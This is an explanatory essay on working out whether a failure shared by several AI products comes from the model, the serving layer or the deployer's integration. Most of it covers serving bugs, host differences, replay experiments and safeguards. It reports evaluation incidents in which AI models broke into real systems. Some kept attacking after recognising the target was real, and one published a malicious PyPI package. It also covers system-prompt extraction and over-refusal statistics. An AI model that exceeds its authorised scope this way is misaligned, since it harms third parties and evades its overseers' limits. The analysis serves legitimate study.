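A serving layer can change a model's answers while the weights stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains how three bugs led its Claude models to give worse answers in August and September 2025. Companies can reach Claude through Anthropic's own API, Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, and the bugs affected these routes very differently:

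| Bug | Anthropic's own service | Amazon Bedrock | Google Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers configured for much longer texts | 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour | 0.18% at the peak | Under 0.0004% |
| Servers gave out-of-place characters a high probability | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Not affected | Not affected |
| Software sometimes lost the most probable next word | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Not affected | Not affected |

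The second bug could put Thai characters in the middle of an answer to an English question. A reporter who saw this in three products, each running a different Claude model, might have suspected a defect inherited from a common ancestor. If a fourth product used the same models through Bedrock and never produced the characters, that would have suggested the fault was in Anthropic's servers instead.

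The third bug could produce an error that looked ordinary, unlike stray characters, which look like a technical fault. Claude uses several chips at once to calculate a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one), and software then picks at random from the more probable tokens. Anthropic used a shortcut to find those tokens quickly. Under certain conditions the shortcut returned completely wrong results, which could exclude the most probable token.

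Suppose a model is stating a cancellation period and gives "30" a probability of 95%, "14" a probability of 4%, and everything else combined 1%. If the software loses "30", then "14" has 80% of the remaining probability. If this happens in one in ten requests, the share of customers who are told "14 days" rises from 4% to 11.6%, even though the model's weights give the right answer a 95% probability every time.

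Anthropic first noticed lost tokens in December 2024 and put in a workaround. In August 2025 it rewrote the code and removed the workaround because it thought it had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed the deeper bug. This is another case of masking, but inside the provider's own systems. A change log that lists only additions could miss the removal that started the failure.

Serving faults also tend to affect some users more than others. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so a user whose first message went to the wrong server was likely to have later messages sent there too. One customer could see repeated failures while another saw none. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, during the affected period had at least one misrouted message. If the reporter's three colleagues each ask the gym's assistant ten questions, they may get three clusters of similar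 answers rather than 30 independent results.

The date of a failure matters as much as the route. Anthropic completed its fixes by 18 September, so an investigator who repeated the questions in October would have found nothing wrong. *Model output quality* (2025), on Anthropic's status page, records the investigation and the fixes, but users had begun to complain in early August. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. A provider's statement that it knows of no fault is therefore only modest evidence that there wasn't one, especially in the first few weeks.

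### The same weights on different hosts

When a company publishes a model's weights, many hosts can run the model, and customers may get different behaviour from each. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, tests hosts for this reason. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* counts tool calls, in which a model uses other software to do something such as look up an order. In the results for 15 November 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking made 1,958 tool calls through Moonshot's main service, 1,984 through its Turbo service and 1,703 through the host Fireworks, all on the same test.

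The two Moonshot services differed by 26 calls, a rough guide to ordinary variation. The model made 255 fewer calls on Fireworks than on the main service, a gap of about 13%. All 1,703 calls on Fireworks were in the right format, so a check for badly formed calls alone would have missed the difference. Fireworks wasn't necessarily doing worse, because a model can also call a tool when it shouldn't. But if the gym's assistant has to call a tool to read the current terms, it could give more outdated answers on a host where the model calls tools less often.

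Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says that Moonshot's tests found widespread differences between hosts. Many of the odd benchmark scores users had reported came from wrong randomness settings, but some differences were harder to explain. Moonshot has an interest in blaming hosts for bad results, and this account gives no figures for individual hosts, but it describes tests that outsiders can run. One uses difficult mathematics problems with very long answers, because some faults show up only after a lot of text. A host could correctly answer the reporter's one-line question about cancelling an order and still fail in a long conversation.

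Separate hosts can also share a fault. Before a model reads a conversation, a file called a chat template arranges the messages in the layout the model learned in training. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a developer's attempt to match Moonshot's own tool-calling results for Kimi K2 using vLLM, a popular program for running models. The post advises people to use copies of Kimi K2 with newer chat templates. If five hosts had all downloaded the same faulty template, they would all fail in the same way, and the fault would appear to be in the model's weights until somebody compared the hosts with Moonshot's own API.

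In such a case, the provider may be responsible even though the weights are sound. The distinction matters because correcting a template can take minutes, whereas correcting the weights usually requires more training.

### Different models in one contractor's tests

In 2026, AI models from several developers broke into outside companies' systems during capture-the-flag exercises, which are security tests where a model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. Developers often run these tests without the usual safeguards to measure what a model can do. These incidents are the opposite of the reporter's case, because the models were different and the test setup was similar.

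On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that three of its models had gained access to three real organisations' systems. All three had been taking tests in an environment built by Irregular, a security contractor. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) described a similar incident in one of Irregular's tests. Meta disclosed its own incident the next day, and *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) quotes Irregular's reply that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue". In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which had happened in January. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the same partner had built all four tests.

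Two other incidents from the same summer look similar but didn't involve Irregular:

| Incident | Models | Irregular's test? | How the models reached the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's four | An early Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model | Yes | A misconfiguration left it available |
| OpenAI's, disclosed on 4 August | OpenAI models, not named | Yes | A misconfiguration left it available |
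| Meta's, disclosed on 5 August | Muse Spark 1.1, according to press reports | Yes | A misconfiguration left it available |
| UK AI Security Institute | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 | No | The institute allowed it on purpose |
| Hugging Face, a platform for AI models | Several OpenAI models | No | The models exploited an unknown security flaw |

Irregular's tests are easy to confuse with the British institute's work. For example, CyberScoop includes GPT-5.6 Sol among the models in Irregular's tests, but OpenAI's statement names that model only in connection with the British institute.

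The argument for blaming the configuration is strong. In Irregular's tests for Anthropic and OpenAI, the instructions wrongly told the models that they had no internet access. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* adds that its engineers gave a fictional target company a name that turned out to match a real web domain. Models from different developers then attacked that domain. Their failures match in a very specific detail, as with the invented Form C-12, and it's hard to imagine a training defect that would lead several companies' models to the same little-known website.

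Irregular says the site lacked common security practices and that most leading models could easily exploit it. It concludes that the incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model. In July, Anthropic also thought its three incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developers intend.

But the matching name explains only some of the incidents. Irregular traces the issue to "a single evaluation scenario", while Anthropic says each of its three incidents had a different scenario. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. In another, the internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets on the internet before breaking into one company's application. Anthropic doesn't mention a matching name in either case, so the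 open internet connection is a better candidate for the common cause.

None of these break-ins could have happened without that connection, but having it rarely led to one. Anthropic found six runs with unauthorised access among the 141,006 in which Claude could have reached the internet, or about 1 in 23,500. Irregular puts the rate at under 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations and says that the models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs.

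Such low rates make it hard to compare developers. If another company's model had the same rate as Claude, it would still have a 65% chance of no incidents in 10,000 runs, so a clean record would be weak evidence that the model fails less often.

The case for blaming the models rests on what they did after signs appeared that the targets were real. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually wrote in its reasoning that the target was a real system, but it continued the attack. Mythos 5 wrote early in its reasoning that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then concluded that everything was simulated, partly because the year on the computers was 2026. To register for PyPI, it had tried several ways to get a phone number before finding an email service that didn't require one. The internal research model stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

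Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from this comparison because it wasn't a controlled experiment. Each model had a different scenario, which could explain the difference in conduct. The Opus 4.7 runs are more informative on their own, because the false instruction about internet access can't fully excuse an attack that continued after the model had identified the target as real. Anthropic's emphasis seems to have changed. In September, it published a second assessment that included the fourth incident, and SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the company was most concerned about Mythos 5's reckless behaviour.

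The British institute's test gives another reason to take the models' conduct seriously, because it shows that this kind of failure can happen without a misconfiguration. The test had no accidental internet connection, yet Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions. OpenAI reports that the institute identified 19 events, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. The setup may have contributed here too, since the institute hadn't explicitly told the models how they could use the internet.

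The setup and the models probably both contributed to the failure. Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly listed which systems were in scope. A developer could test this by rerunning the scenarios in a sealed copy of the internet, with and without such a list, and counting how often each model attacks a system that is out of scope.

No developer could have seen on its own that its competitors had the same problem, so finding the pattern depended on the contractor, Irregular. Anthropic told Irregular about its three incidents on 27 July, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI about the one involving OpenAI's models. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company then declined to say whether other clients were affected. The Record later noted that Irregular's published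 account also gave no total number of incidents.

The developers' records weren't complete either. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, and found them only while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. According to Stan, finding all four incidents eventually required scanning about 481 million transcripts. An investigator who knows of three similar failures should therefore ask the shared contractor for its client list, then ask each client to search its own logs.

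### Leaked system prompts

Responsibility for a shared failure is probably hardest to divide between the model and the integration when the failure is a leaked system prompt. A model receives the system prompt and the user's message as parts of one text, and a user can sometimes get it to repeat the prompt. The leak matters little if the prompt contains only an instruction to be polite, but a great deal if the gym's developers have put a staff discount code or a password in it.

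OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance, advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret and not to keep passwords in it. By that standard, a harmful leak is mainly the deployer's mistake. But the deployer can fairly reply that a model that reveals its prompt after being told not to has failed to follow a clear instruction.

To see why both sides can seem right, suppose 40 companies use the same model and ten have put something confidential in their prompts. A tester tries once to extract each product's prompt, and the model repeats it half the time.

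| Change | Prompts leaked | Leaks of confidential information |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 5 |
| A model that repeats its instructions 10% of the time | 4 | 1 |
| Same model, but the companies remove the confidential information | 20 | 0 |

The choice of model explains most cases in which a product reveals its instructions, but companies can eliminate leaks of secrets without changing the model. The reporter has to specify in the matching rule which of these counts as the failure. As with wrong answers, only a failure rate above that of rival models suggests a defect particular to this one.

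The content of the leaked prompts can also help show whether the products share an integration. If five companies' products reveal the same password, the companies almost certainly got it from one vendor or template. If each product reveals a different secret, five teams probably made the same mistake separately, and the model's tendency to repeat its instructions is a more plausible common factor.

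Leaked prompts may also show shared text that could explain other failures, but a model repeating its instructions can leave parts out or invent plausible ones. It's safer to ask the companies for the original prompts, with the dates of any changes, than to rely on text posted online.

Even if the genuine prompts of the furniture retailer, the phone company and the gym all contain the same sentence about 14 days, that sentence may not explain the failure, because the model might have given the same answer without it.

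## Replacing one component at a time

The most direct way to find out whether a sentence in the system prompt caused the 14-day answer is to delete that sentence and ask the question again. An investigator can do the same with the model, the help pages and the guardrail. These tests require access to the product's parts, so the deployer, its vendor or an auditor working with them usually runs them, while an outsider can only try them on a copy.

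### Saving the failure and replaying it

To repeat a failure, the furniture retailer needs to save everything the model received: the system prompt, the earlier messages, the customer's question, the retrieved passages in their original order and the results of any tool calls. It should also record the exact model snapshot and the settings, including the one for randomness.

The next step is to send the saved text many times without changing anything, to measure a baseline failure rate. The randomness setting should be the one customers get. Setting it to zero makes results more consistent, but the model then nearly always gives its most probable answer. If the model is 60% likely to answer "30 days" and 40% likely to answer "14 days", a test at zero could find no failures even though four in ten customers get the wrong answer.

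A saved copy can be incomplete without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved a simulated task at 24 points and restarted it from each. A fixed program replaced the language model, and the simulated tools failed at random. Five copies restarted from the same point always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state lacked the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool failed. Restoring that position made all 24 cases match the original run.

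The retailer should therefore compare its replays with the live assistant as well as with each other. It may be unable to reproduce answers exactly when the model runs on a provider's servers, but it can still compare failure rates. If the live assistant says 14 days in 60 of 100 attempts and the replay does so in 20, something is missing from the saved copy.

As with the matching rule, the retailer should decide beforehand what counts as a failure. A criterion such as "says 14 days" leaves it unclear whether "usually 14 days, but check your contract" counts. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models in four configurations and published the plan for the main experiment in advance. Replacing the study's automated judge with a list of keywords for spotting refusals would have changed four of five exploratory findings, reversing some of them.

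The grading should be blind too, but blind graders can still be wrong. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) had a language model sort answers into six types without seeing the prompts that produced them. In a check of 105 answers, a human rater agreed with the final label on only 72.

### Swapping the parts

Each replacement should change one thing, which is harder than it sounds:

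| Part | Replacement | What might change by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Another provider's model with the same prompt and passages | Default settings, or the new provider's own safety filter |
| System prompt | The same prompt without the sentence about 14 days | The prompt's length, unless a neutral sentence fills the gap |
| Retrieved documents | The current help page in place of the old one | The number and order of the passages |
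| Guardrail | The same product with the guardrail off | Automatic retries that the guardrail used to trigger |

When the model writes its own search queries, replacing it can also change which passages are retrieved. Model A might search for "cancel sofa" and get the old help page, while model B searches for "right to cancel online order" and gets the new one. If the retailer gives both models the passages that A found, both may answer "14 days". If each model runs its own search, B may answer "30 days". The first test measures only how the models use the same passages, while the second also includes the effect of their searches. Both are fair tests, but the retailer has to report which one it ran.

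Removing a component is also informative only if the component would have been active during the test. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) describes a system for medical tasks in which mechanisms can be switched off one at a time. One mechanism summarises old messages, but only when the conversation gets long. Switching it off during a short conversation would change nothing, and someone could wrongly conclude that it never matters. The same mistake is possible with a guardrail that didn't react to the cancellation question.

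Finally, one changed answer isn't enough to show that a component caused a failure. *CausalFlow* (2026), a method for finding the step at which an AI agent went wrong, counts a step as responsible if at least one of several replacements turns failure into success. If the model's answers vary between runs, almost any step can meet that test. For example, if the retailer's assistant fails 60% of the time, five reruns with a replacement that makes no difference still have a 92% chance of producing at least one right answer. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) is much safer because it compares the whole distribution of outcomes.

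### A two-by-two example

Changing parts one at a time misses what happens when two of them change together. A full factorial design runs every combination. Four parts with two versions each give 16 configurations, but two parts are enough to show how it works. Suppose the retailer's assistant uses model A with integration P, and the auditor also has model B and integration Q. These are the invented failure rates:

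| | Integration P | Integration Q |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 10% |
| Model B | 12% | 2% |

Three numbers summarise the table:

- **Average model effect:** ½ × [(30 − 12) + (10 − 2)] = 13 points
- **Average integration effect:** ½ × [(30 − 10) + (12 − 2)] = 15 points
- **Interaction:** (30 − 12) − (10 − 2) = 10 points

The interaction is how much the effect of one part depends on the other. Here, replacing model A prevents 18 failures per 100 requests with integration P but only 8 with integration Q.

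Replacing only the model reduces the retailer's failures by 18 per 100 requests, from 30 to 12. Replacing only the integration reduces them by 20, and replacing both reduces them by 28, which is less than the 38 you get by adding the separate reductions. If neither change creates new failures, at least 10 of the original failures would have disappeared after either change alone. Those failures needed both model A and integration P, so there is no fact about which of the two contributed more to them.

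Any division of the 28 points therefore depends on a convention. If the model is replaced first, it accounts for 18 points and the integration for 10. If the integration is replaced first, it accounts for 20 and the model for 8. Averaging the two orders gives 13 for the model and 15 for the integration, the same as the average effects. This average is called the Shapley value, and *Causal Agent Replay* uses it to handle interactions between an agent's steps. It's a reasonable way to divide blame, but a poor guide to which component to replace. A retailer that can't change its model should care about the 20 points it can gain by replacing the integration.

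The interaction also depends on how people measure it. Changing the model helps more with integration P in percentage points, but more with Q as a proportion, since it removes 80% of the failures with Q and 60% with P. Some interaction in percentage points was unavoidable, because without it model B with integration Q would need an impossible failure rate of −8%. An auditor should publish all four rates so that readers can make either comparison.

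Unrelated products rarely cover all four combinations of two models and two integrations. If every company that uses integration P also uses model A, their records can't be used to separate the effect of P from the effect of A. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) makes a similar point about AI leaderboards, where the analysis depends on some of the software around the models appearing in more than one benchmark.

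### How large interactions are in practice

Sometimes the interaction between a method and a model is small enough to ignore. In *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026), a new method for repairing code beat its rival by 22.2 points with one model and 18.5 with another, a difference of 3.7 points.

But some interactions are large enough to make the average useless. One of Gringras's configurations splits a question into parts, sends them to several copies of the model and combines the answers. On a test that gives higher scores for less sycophancy, this lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Those changes average to a gain of 1 point. The splitting step often dropped the multiple-choice options, so the copies were answering a different kind of question. This was an integration fault, but its effect depended on the model.

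It would help to know in advance which models are sensitive to the software around them. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a comparison on a test for general AI assistants, found that the effects differed between models, but not in line with its prediction that weaker models would be more sensitive.

Wang, Zhao and Ding estimated how much the surrounding software affects scores. They ran five models in each of five agent systems on 107 medical tasks, three times each, for 8,025 runs. The choice of system, together with its interaction with the model, accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. On questions about long patient histories, one model scored 49% in one system and 77% in another.

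Gringras attributes only 0.5% of the variation to the surrounding software, but this figure is not directly comparable with Wang, Zhao and Ding's. It leaves out interactions between the software and the model, and it is a share of a total that includes differences between benchmarks. Wang, Zhao and Ding excluded those differences by analysing each kind of task separately. Neither percentage measures how much of the 14-day failure comes from the retailer's integration.

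### Changing the system prompt of a fixed model

In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) studied the system prompt alone. They told six models the user's identity, either in the system prompt or in the user's own message, and asked them to describe 50 demographic groups. They then measured how much the negativity of each description varied with the user's identity. For five of the six models, it varied more when the identity was in the system prompt. The gap between the two placements was largest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 0.335, and practically zero for GPT-4o-mini, at −0.003.

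This is good evidence that a system prompt can change a fixed model's output, and that the size of the change depends on the model. It's weaker evidence about the effect of position, because the two versions also differed in content. The system prompt included an instruction to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", which the user's message didn't contain. That instruction could explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet's description of centrists to a user identified as a socialist was hostile in one version and neutral in the other. Putting the same instruction in both versions would have isolated the effect of position.

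Gupta and Tanwisuth ran a larger experiment in 2026, with 13 models and eight kinds of system prompt at three levels of clarity. They asked whether prompts make models better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, or just readier to refuse. If H is the share of unsafe requests a model refuses and F is the share of safe ones, then:

- discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- refusal threshold: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

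Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means the model separates the two kinds of request better, and a lower c means it refuses more requests of both kinds.

How well unsafe requests were distinguished from safe ones depended mostly on the model. The prompt mainly changed the threshold for refusing, which was 0.553 with prompts that emphasised answering and 0.302 with prompts that emphasised refusing. The threshold was lower with the refusing prompts for all 13 models. At these thresholds, a model with an average ability to distinguish the two kinds of request would refuse 74% of unsafe requests and 4% of safe ones with the answering prompts, and 81% and 7% with the refusing prompts.

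An investigator could start from this pattern. If several products refuse too many harmless requests, their prompts are worth testing first. If the products also answer harmful ones, the model is the more likely cause. But Gupta and Tanwisuth tested the three most advanced models on only 28 to 30 requests each, so the pattern is less certain for those models.

The effect of changing a prompt also depends on the type of question. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (2026) found that the choice of prompt explained 43% of the variation in outputs on a set of maths problems, where models write out their steps, but under 2% on a general-knowledge test where many questions have one standard answer. These figures measure how similar the outputs were, not whether they were right. They suggest that changing the tone of the retailer's prompt may hardly affect the cancellation answer,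 whereas adding a sentence that states the cancellation period obviously could.

### How many runs are enough

The number of runs depends on the smallest difference that matters. For two failure rates p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each configuration is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of a false alarm when the rates are equal (the usual significance level), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). The formula gives about 432 runs per configuration to distinguish 5% from 10%, and a slightly more exact version gives 435. Larger differences need far fewer runs, and about 80 per configuration are enough to distinguish 30% from 12%, the two models' rates with integration P.

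Detecting an interaction takes more runs, because the estimate combines the uncertainty of four rates. In the two-by-two example, about 50 runs per configuration would be enough to detect the average model effect of 13 points, but detecting the 10-point interaction would take about 335 per configuration.

A factorial design can still save work, because every run helps estimate the average effect of every part. Suppose the retailer wants to detect an average change from 5% to 10% for each of its four parts. Running each of the 16 configurations 55 times takes 880 runs and gives 440 runs with each version of every part. Testing one change at a time against a common baseline would take 435 runs in each of five configurations, or 2,175 in total.

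A configuration that shows no failures in testing may still fail occasionally. If its true failure rate were 1%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent runs (0.99³⁰⁰). After 300 clean runs, the retailer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. The runs have to be independent, so it's better to mix the configurations and spread the runs over several days than to send all 300 in one batch, which may go to a single faulty server.

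Even then, the 1% applies only to the text that the retailer replayed. Suppose an assistant always fails on 10% of customers' questions and never on the rest. Someone who picks one question at random and runs it 300 times has a 90% chance of seeing no failures, and could then report a failure rate below 1% when the true rate is 10%. Estimating how many customers a failure affects requires testing many different questions, ideally from real customers.

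A small change in wording can greatly affect how a product responds. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*. When they asked about a product in the form "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus responded incorrectly 6% of the time. When they left out "is", as speakers of African American English and Singaporean English often do, Rufus searched for other products instead of answering 69% of the time. Repeating the first question wouldn't have revealed this, because Rufus consistently gave the same response to the same prompt.

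### Testing a copy of a secret product

Harvey and colleagues suggest that auditors outside the company build a copy of the product, and they tried this with Rufus. They gave GPT-4o-mini a system prompt that someone had posted online as Rufus's own, though they couldn't verify that it was. They compared how often the real assistant and the copy were "unsure", meaning they asked for clarification or said they lacked information.

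The copy and the original agreed on more than 90% of the prompts they both received, and both did worse with the less privileged dialects. Agreement could be this high by chance if unsure answers are rare. If each assistant were unsure 5% of the time, independently, they would agree 90.5% of the time. The similar pattern across dialects is better evidence that the copy resembles the original.

Even so, the copy is little help in explaining what caused the pattern. Rufus runs on Amazon's own model and can search Amazon's product catalogue, so Harvey and colleagues had changed the model, the retrieval and possibly the prompt at once. GPT-4o-mini showed the same weakness, which is some evidence that it isn't peculiar to Amazon's model. The researchers couldn't use the copy to test whether Rufus's answers were correct, because it had no product information.

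Harvey and colleagues advise auditors to ask whether they know the underlying model, the system prompt and any guardrails before relying on a copy of a product. They also advise checking the copy against a few manual tests of the real product, and propose changing one part of the copy at a time to learn what each part does. A reporter could do this with a copy of the gym's assistant, but the results might not apply to the real one. The failed attempts to reproduce chatbots through the API showed that a prompt circulating online may not be enough to recreate a product.

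A reporter who has to guess the prompt should try several wordings. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), rewording a prompt without changing its information moved scores by 1.3 to 13.3 points. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) found only modest changes when a small model did maths problems under five wordings. If the 14-day answer appears under every wording, the guess probably doesn't matter much.

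Asking the deployer to run the test solves only part of the problem. Neumann and colleagues point out that the provider, the vendor and the deployer can each add instructions without seeing the others'. If the gym deleted its whole system prompt, a vendor's sentence about 14 days could still remain.

### Retired snapshots and prompts tuned for another model

Providers retire old snapshots, sometimes before an investigation starts. If the snapshot that gave the 14-day answer is no longer available, the retailer can run the saved text on its successor, but a correct answer then has two possible explanations. The old snapshot may have had a defect that the provider fixed, or it may also have answered correctly most of the time. If logs show that the old snapshot gave the 14-day answer in 60 of 100 similar conversations, and the successor gives it in 2 of 100 with the same prompts and documents,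 the change of snapshot is a good explanation for the correct answer.

Replacing the model can also bias the comparison in favor of the original. The retailer's developers may have spent months adjusting their prompt to model A, adding a line each time it made a mistake. Model B would then start with instructions written for model A's weaknesses.

Evidence on how much this matters is mixed. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), system prompts optimised for one model and given to another lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), borrowed prompts improved results for 31 of 49 pairs of models and worsened them for 16. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened prompts as far as possible for each of six models. Most of the shortened prompts still worked on other models, but one worked on none of the other five.

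The best response is to run model B twice, once with the retailer's existing prompt and once with a prompt that the retailer's developers have adjusted for B, putting in about as much effort as they did on the original. Suppose B fails 12% of the time with the existing prompt and 4% with the adjusted one. Customers would have experienced the 12% failure rate if the retailer had changed only the model, and a rate closer to 4% if it had built its assistant on B from the start.

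## Testing whether deployers' safeguards remove inherited failures

A retailer that can't change its model can still put a safeguard around it. Each of the six main kinds of safeguard can address only some of the failures that products inherit from a model.

| Safeguard | Needless refusals | Fabrications | Prompt leaks | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the system prompt | Can list what the model may answer | Can state the right fact | Can ask for secrecy, but the model may not comply | Can forbid a topic, but the model may not comply |
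| Input and output filters | Can hide a refusal but not answer the question | Only with a list of facts to check against | Can block text copied from the prompt | Their main use |
| Answers restricted to retrieved documents | Tend to add "I don't know" answers | Work best where the documents cover the question | No effect | Can exclude advice that isn't in the documents |
| Limited permissions | No effect | Can stop a false answer from leading to a wrong action | Can keep a secret where the model can't read it | Limit what the assistant does, not what it tells people |
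| A second model as checker | Can ask for another answer | Only if the checker gets the fact right | Can recognise a reworded leak | Can take the context into account |
| Human review | Can write the missing answer | Only if the reviewer knows the fact | Can remove the leaked text | Can correct it, but too slowly for live chat |

A filter could have kept the refusals out of Amazon's listings, but it couldn't have given the recliner a name. Limited permissions would stop the gym's assistant from issuing a refund by mistake, but the assistant could still tell a customer the wrong cancellation period.

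Most ready-made filters are built to detect kinds of harm that don't include false statements about consumer law. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), researchers gave misinformation prompts in eight languages to ShieldGemma-27B, a filter made from a language model. It classified 6% of the English prompts as unsafe and none of those in Igbo. Another filter, Llama-Guard-3-8B, did significantly better, so the choice of filter matters. But a retailer still shouldn't expect a harm filter to catch a false legal statement such as "14 days".

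### Measuring what a safeguard does

The basic test is to run the same cases with the safeguard on and off. Suppose the furniture retailer sends 1,000 customer questions through its assistant twice, the second time with a safeguard that lets the assistant decline to answer:

| | Right with the safeguard | Wrong with the safeguard | No answer with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without it (800) | 752 | 8 | 40 |
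| Wrong without it (200) | 60 | 50 | 90 |

The safeguard removes 150 of the 200 wrong answers (75%). It also blocks 40 of the 800 right answers (5%) and turns another eight into wrong ones. Wrong answers fall from 200 to 58, but right answers rise only from 800 to 812, because most of the removed errors became "I don't know". Whether the safeguard is worthwhile depends on what customers do next. A customer who gets no answer may phone the shop, while one who is wrongly told "14 days" may keep a sofa they don't want.

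Publishing only the drop in wrong answers would make an assistant that never answers anything look successful. Testing only the questions that customers have complained about would also be a mistake. If the assistant gets each of those wrong 60% of the time, a safeguard that does nothing will appear to fix 40% of them. The retailer can avoid this by including ordinary questions and running the unprotected version twice to see how many answers change between runs.

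*PL-Guard* (2026) has a good design for comparing several safeguards. The researchers sent the same 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts to four versions of a model: one with no safeguard, one with a written policy in its prompt, one with a second model judging its answers, and one with the researchers' own filter. They counted how often each version refused or needlessly limited a safe request, and how often it gave usable harmful guidance. They turned off the randomness in the model's answers, which makes the versions easier to compare. As with the retailer's replays, this can hide failures that customers would see.

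### Restricting a chatbot to a cancer website

Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025) tested retrieval as a safeguard in *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*. They put 62 Japanese-language questions about cancer to GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Each model answered once from its training alone, once from Google search results, and once from the Cancer Information Service, a website run by Japan's National Cancer Center. The site covered 31 of the questions. A clinician checked the answers for fabrications, which here included medical claims without evidence as well as invented names.

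| Version | Covered questions answered (of 31) | Fabrications | Other questions answered (of 31) | Fabrications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no documents | 31 | 12 | 31 | 11 |
| GPT-4, Google results | 14 | 2 | 16 | 6 |
| GPT-4, cancer website | 22 | 0 | 0 | None possible |
| GPT-3.5, no documents | 31 | 15 | 31 | 10 |
| GPT-3.5, Google results | 28 | 3 | 22 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5, cancer website | 30 | 2 | 0 | None possible |

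With the cancer website, GPT-4's fabrications on questions the site covered fell from 12 to none, but it left nine of those questions unanswered. With the same safeguard, GPT-3.5 left only one unanswered but made two fabrications.

The source of the documents mattered at least as much as whether the model had any. On questions the website didn't cover, GPT-3.5 made up information in 10 of 31 answers without documents and in 11 of 22 answers with Google results. Nishisako and colleagues suspect that some of the pages Google found were wrong.

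All six versions apparently received the same instruction to say so when they didn't know the answer. The two without documents still answered every question, which suggests that the instruction alone had little effect.

The test is small, so although GPT-4 fabricated nothing in 22 answers, its true fabrication rate could be as high as about 13%. The test also isn't fully independent, since the researchers work for the organisation that runs the website. The models are old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

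Retrieval doesn't always help. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes one study in which retrieval eliminated fabrications about the contrast agents used in medical scans. In another study, on antibiotics to prevent a heart infection, one model was about as accurate with retrieval as without it, and two others were less accurate. A deployer therefore has to compare results with and without retrieval on its own documents and questions.

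### Filters on ordinary and unfamiliar questions

*TRACE* (2026) compared 18 filters on safe and unsafe material. Some blocked a lot of safe material, and others let through much of the unsafe material. One of the more balanced filters missed 9.58% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 9.11% of safe ones.

Those two rates are similar, but a shop receives far more safe messages than unsafe ones, so the filter will make far more mistakes on safe messages. If 1% of 100,000 messages are unsafe, the filter will catch about 904 of them and miss 96. It will also block about 9,019 harmless messages, so roughly ten out of every eleven blocks will be mistakes.

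This is easy to overlook because many tests use about as many unsafe cases as safe ones. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a test with equal numbers of each, found that filters tended to miss unsafe content rather than flag too much, and that performance varied widely between types of risk. The same filters could produce mostly false alarms in a shop, where unsafe cases are much rarer.

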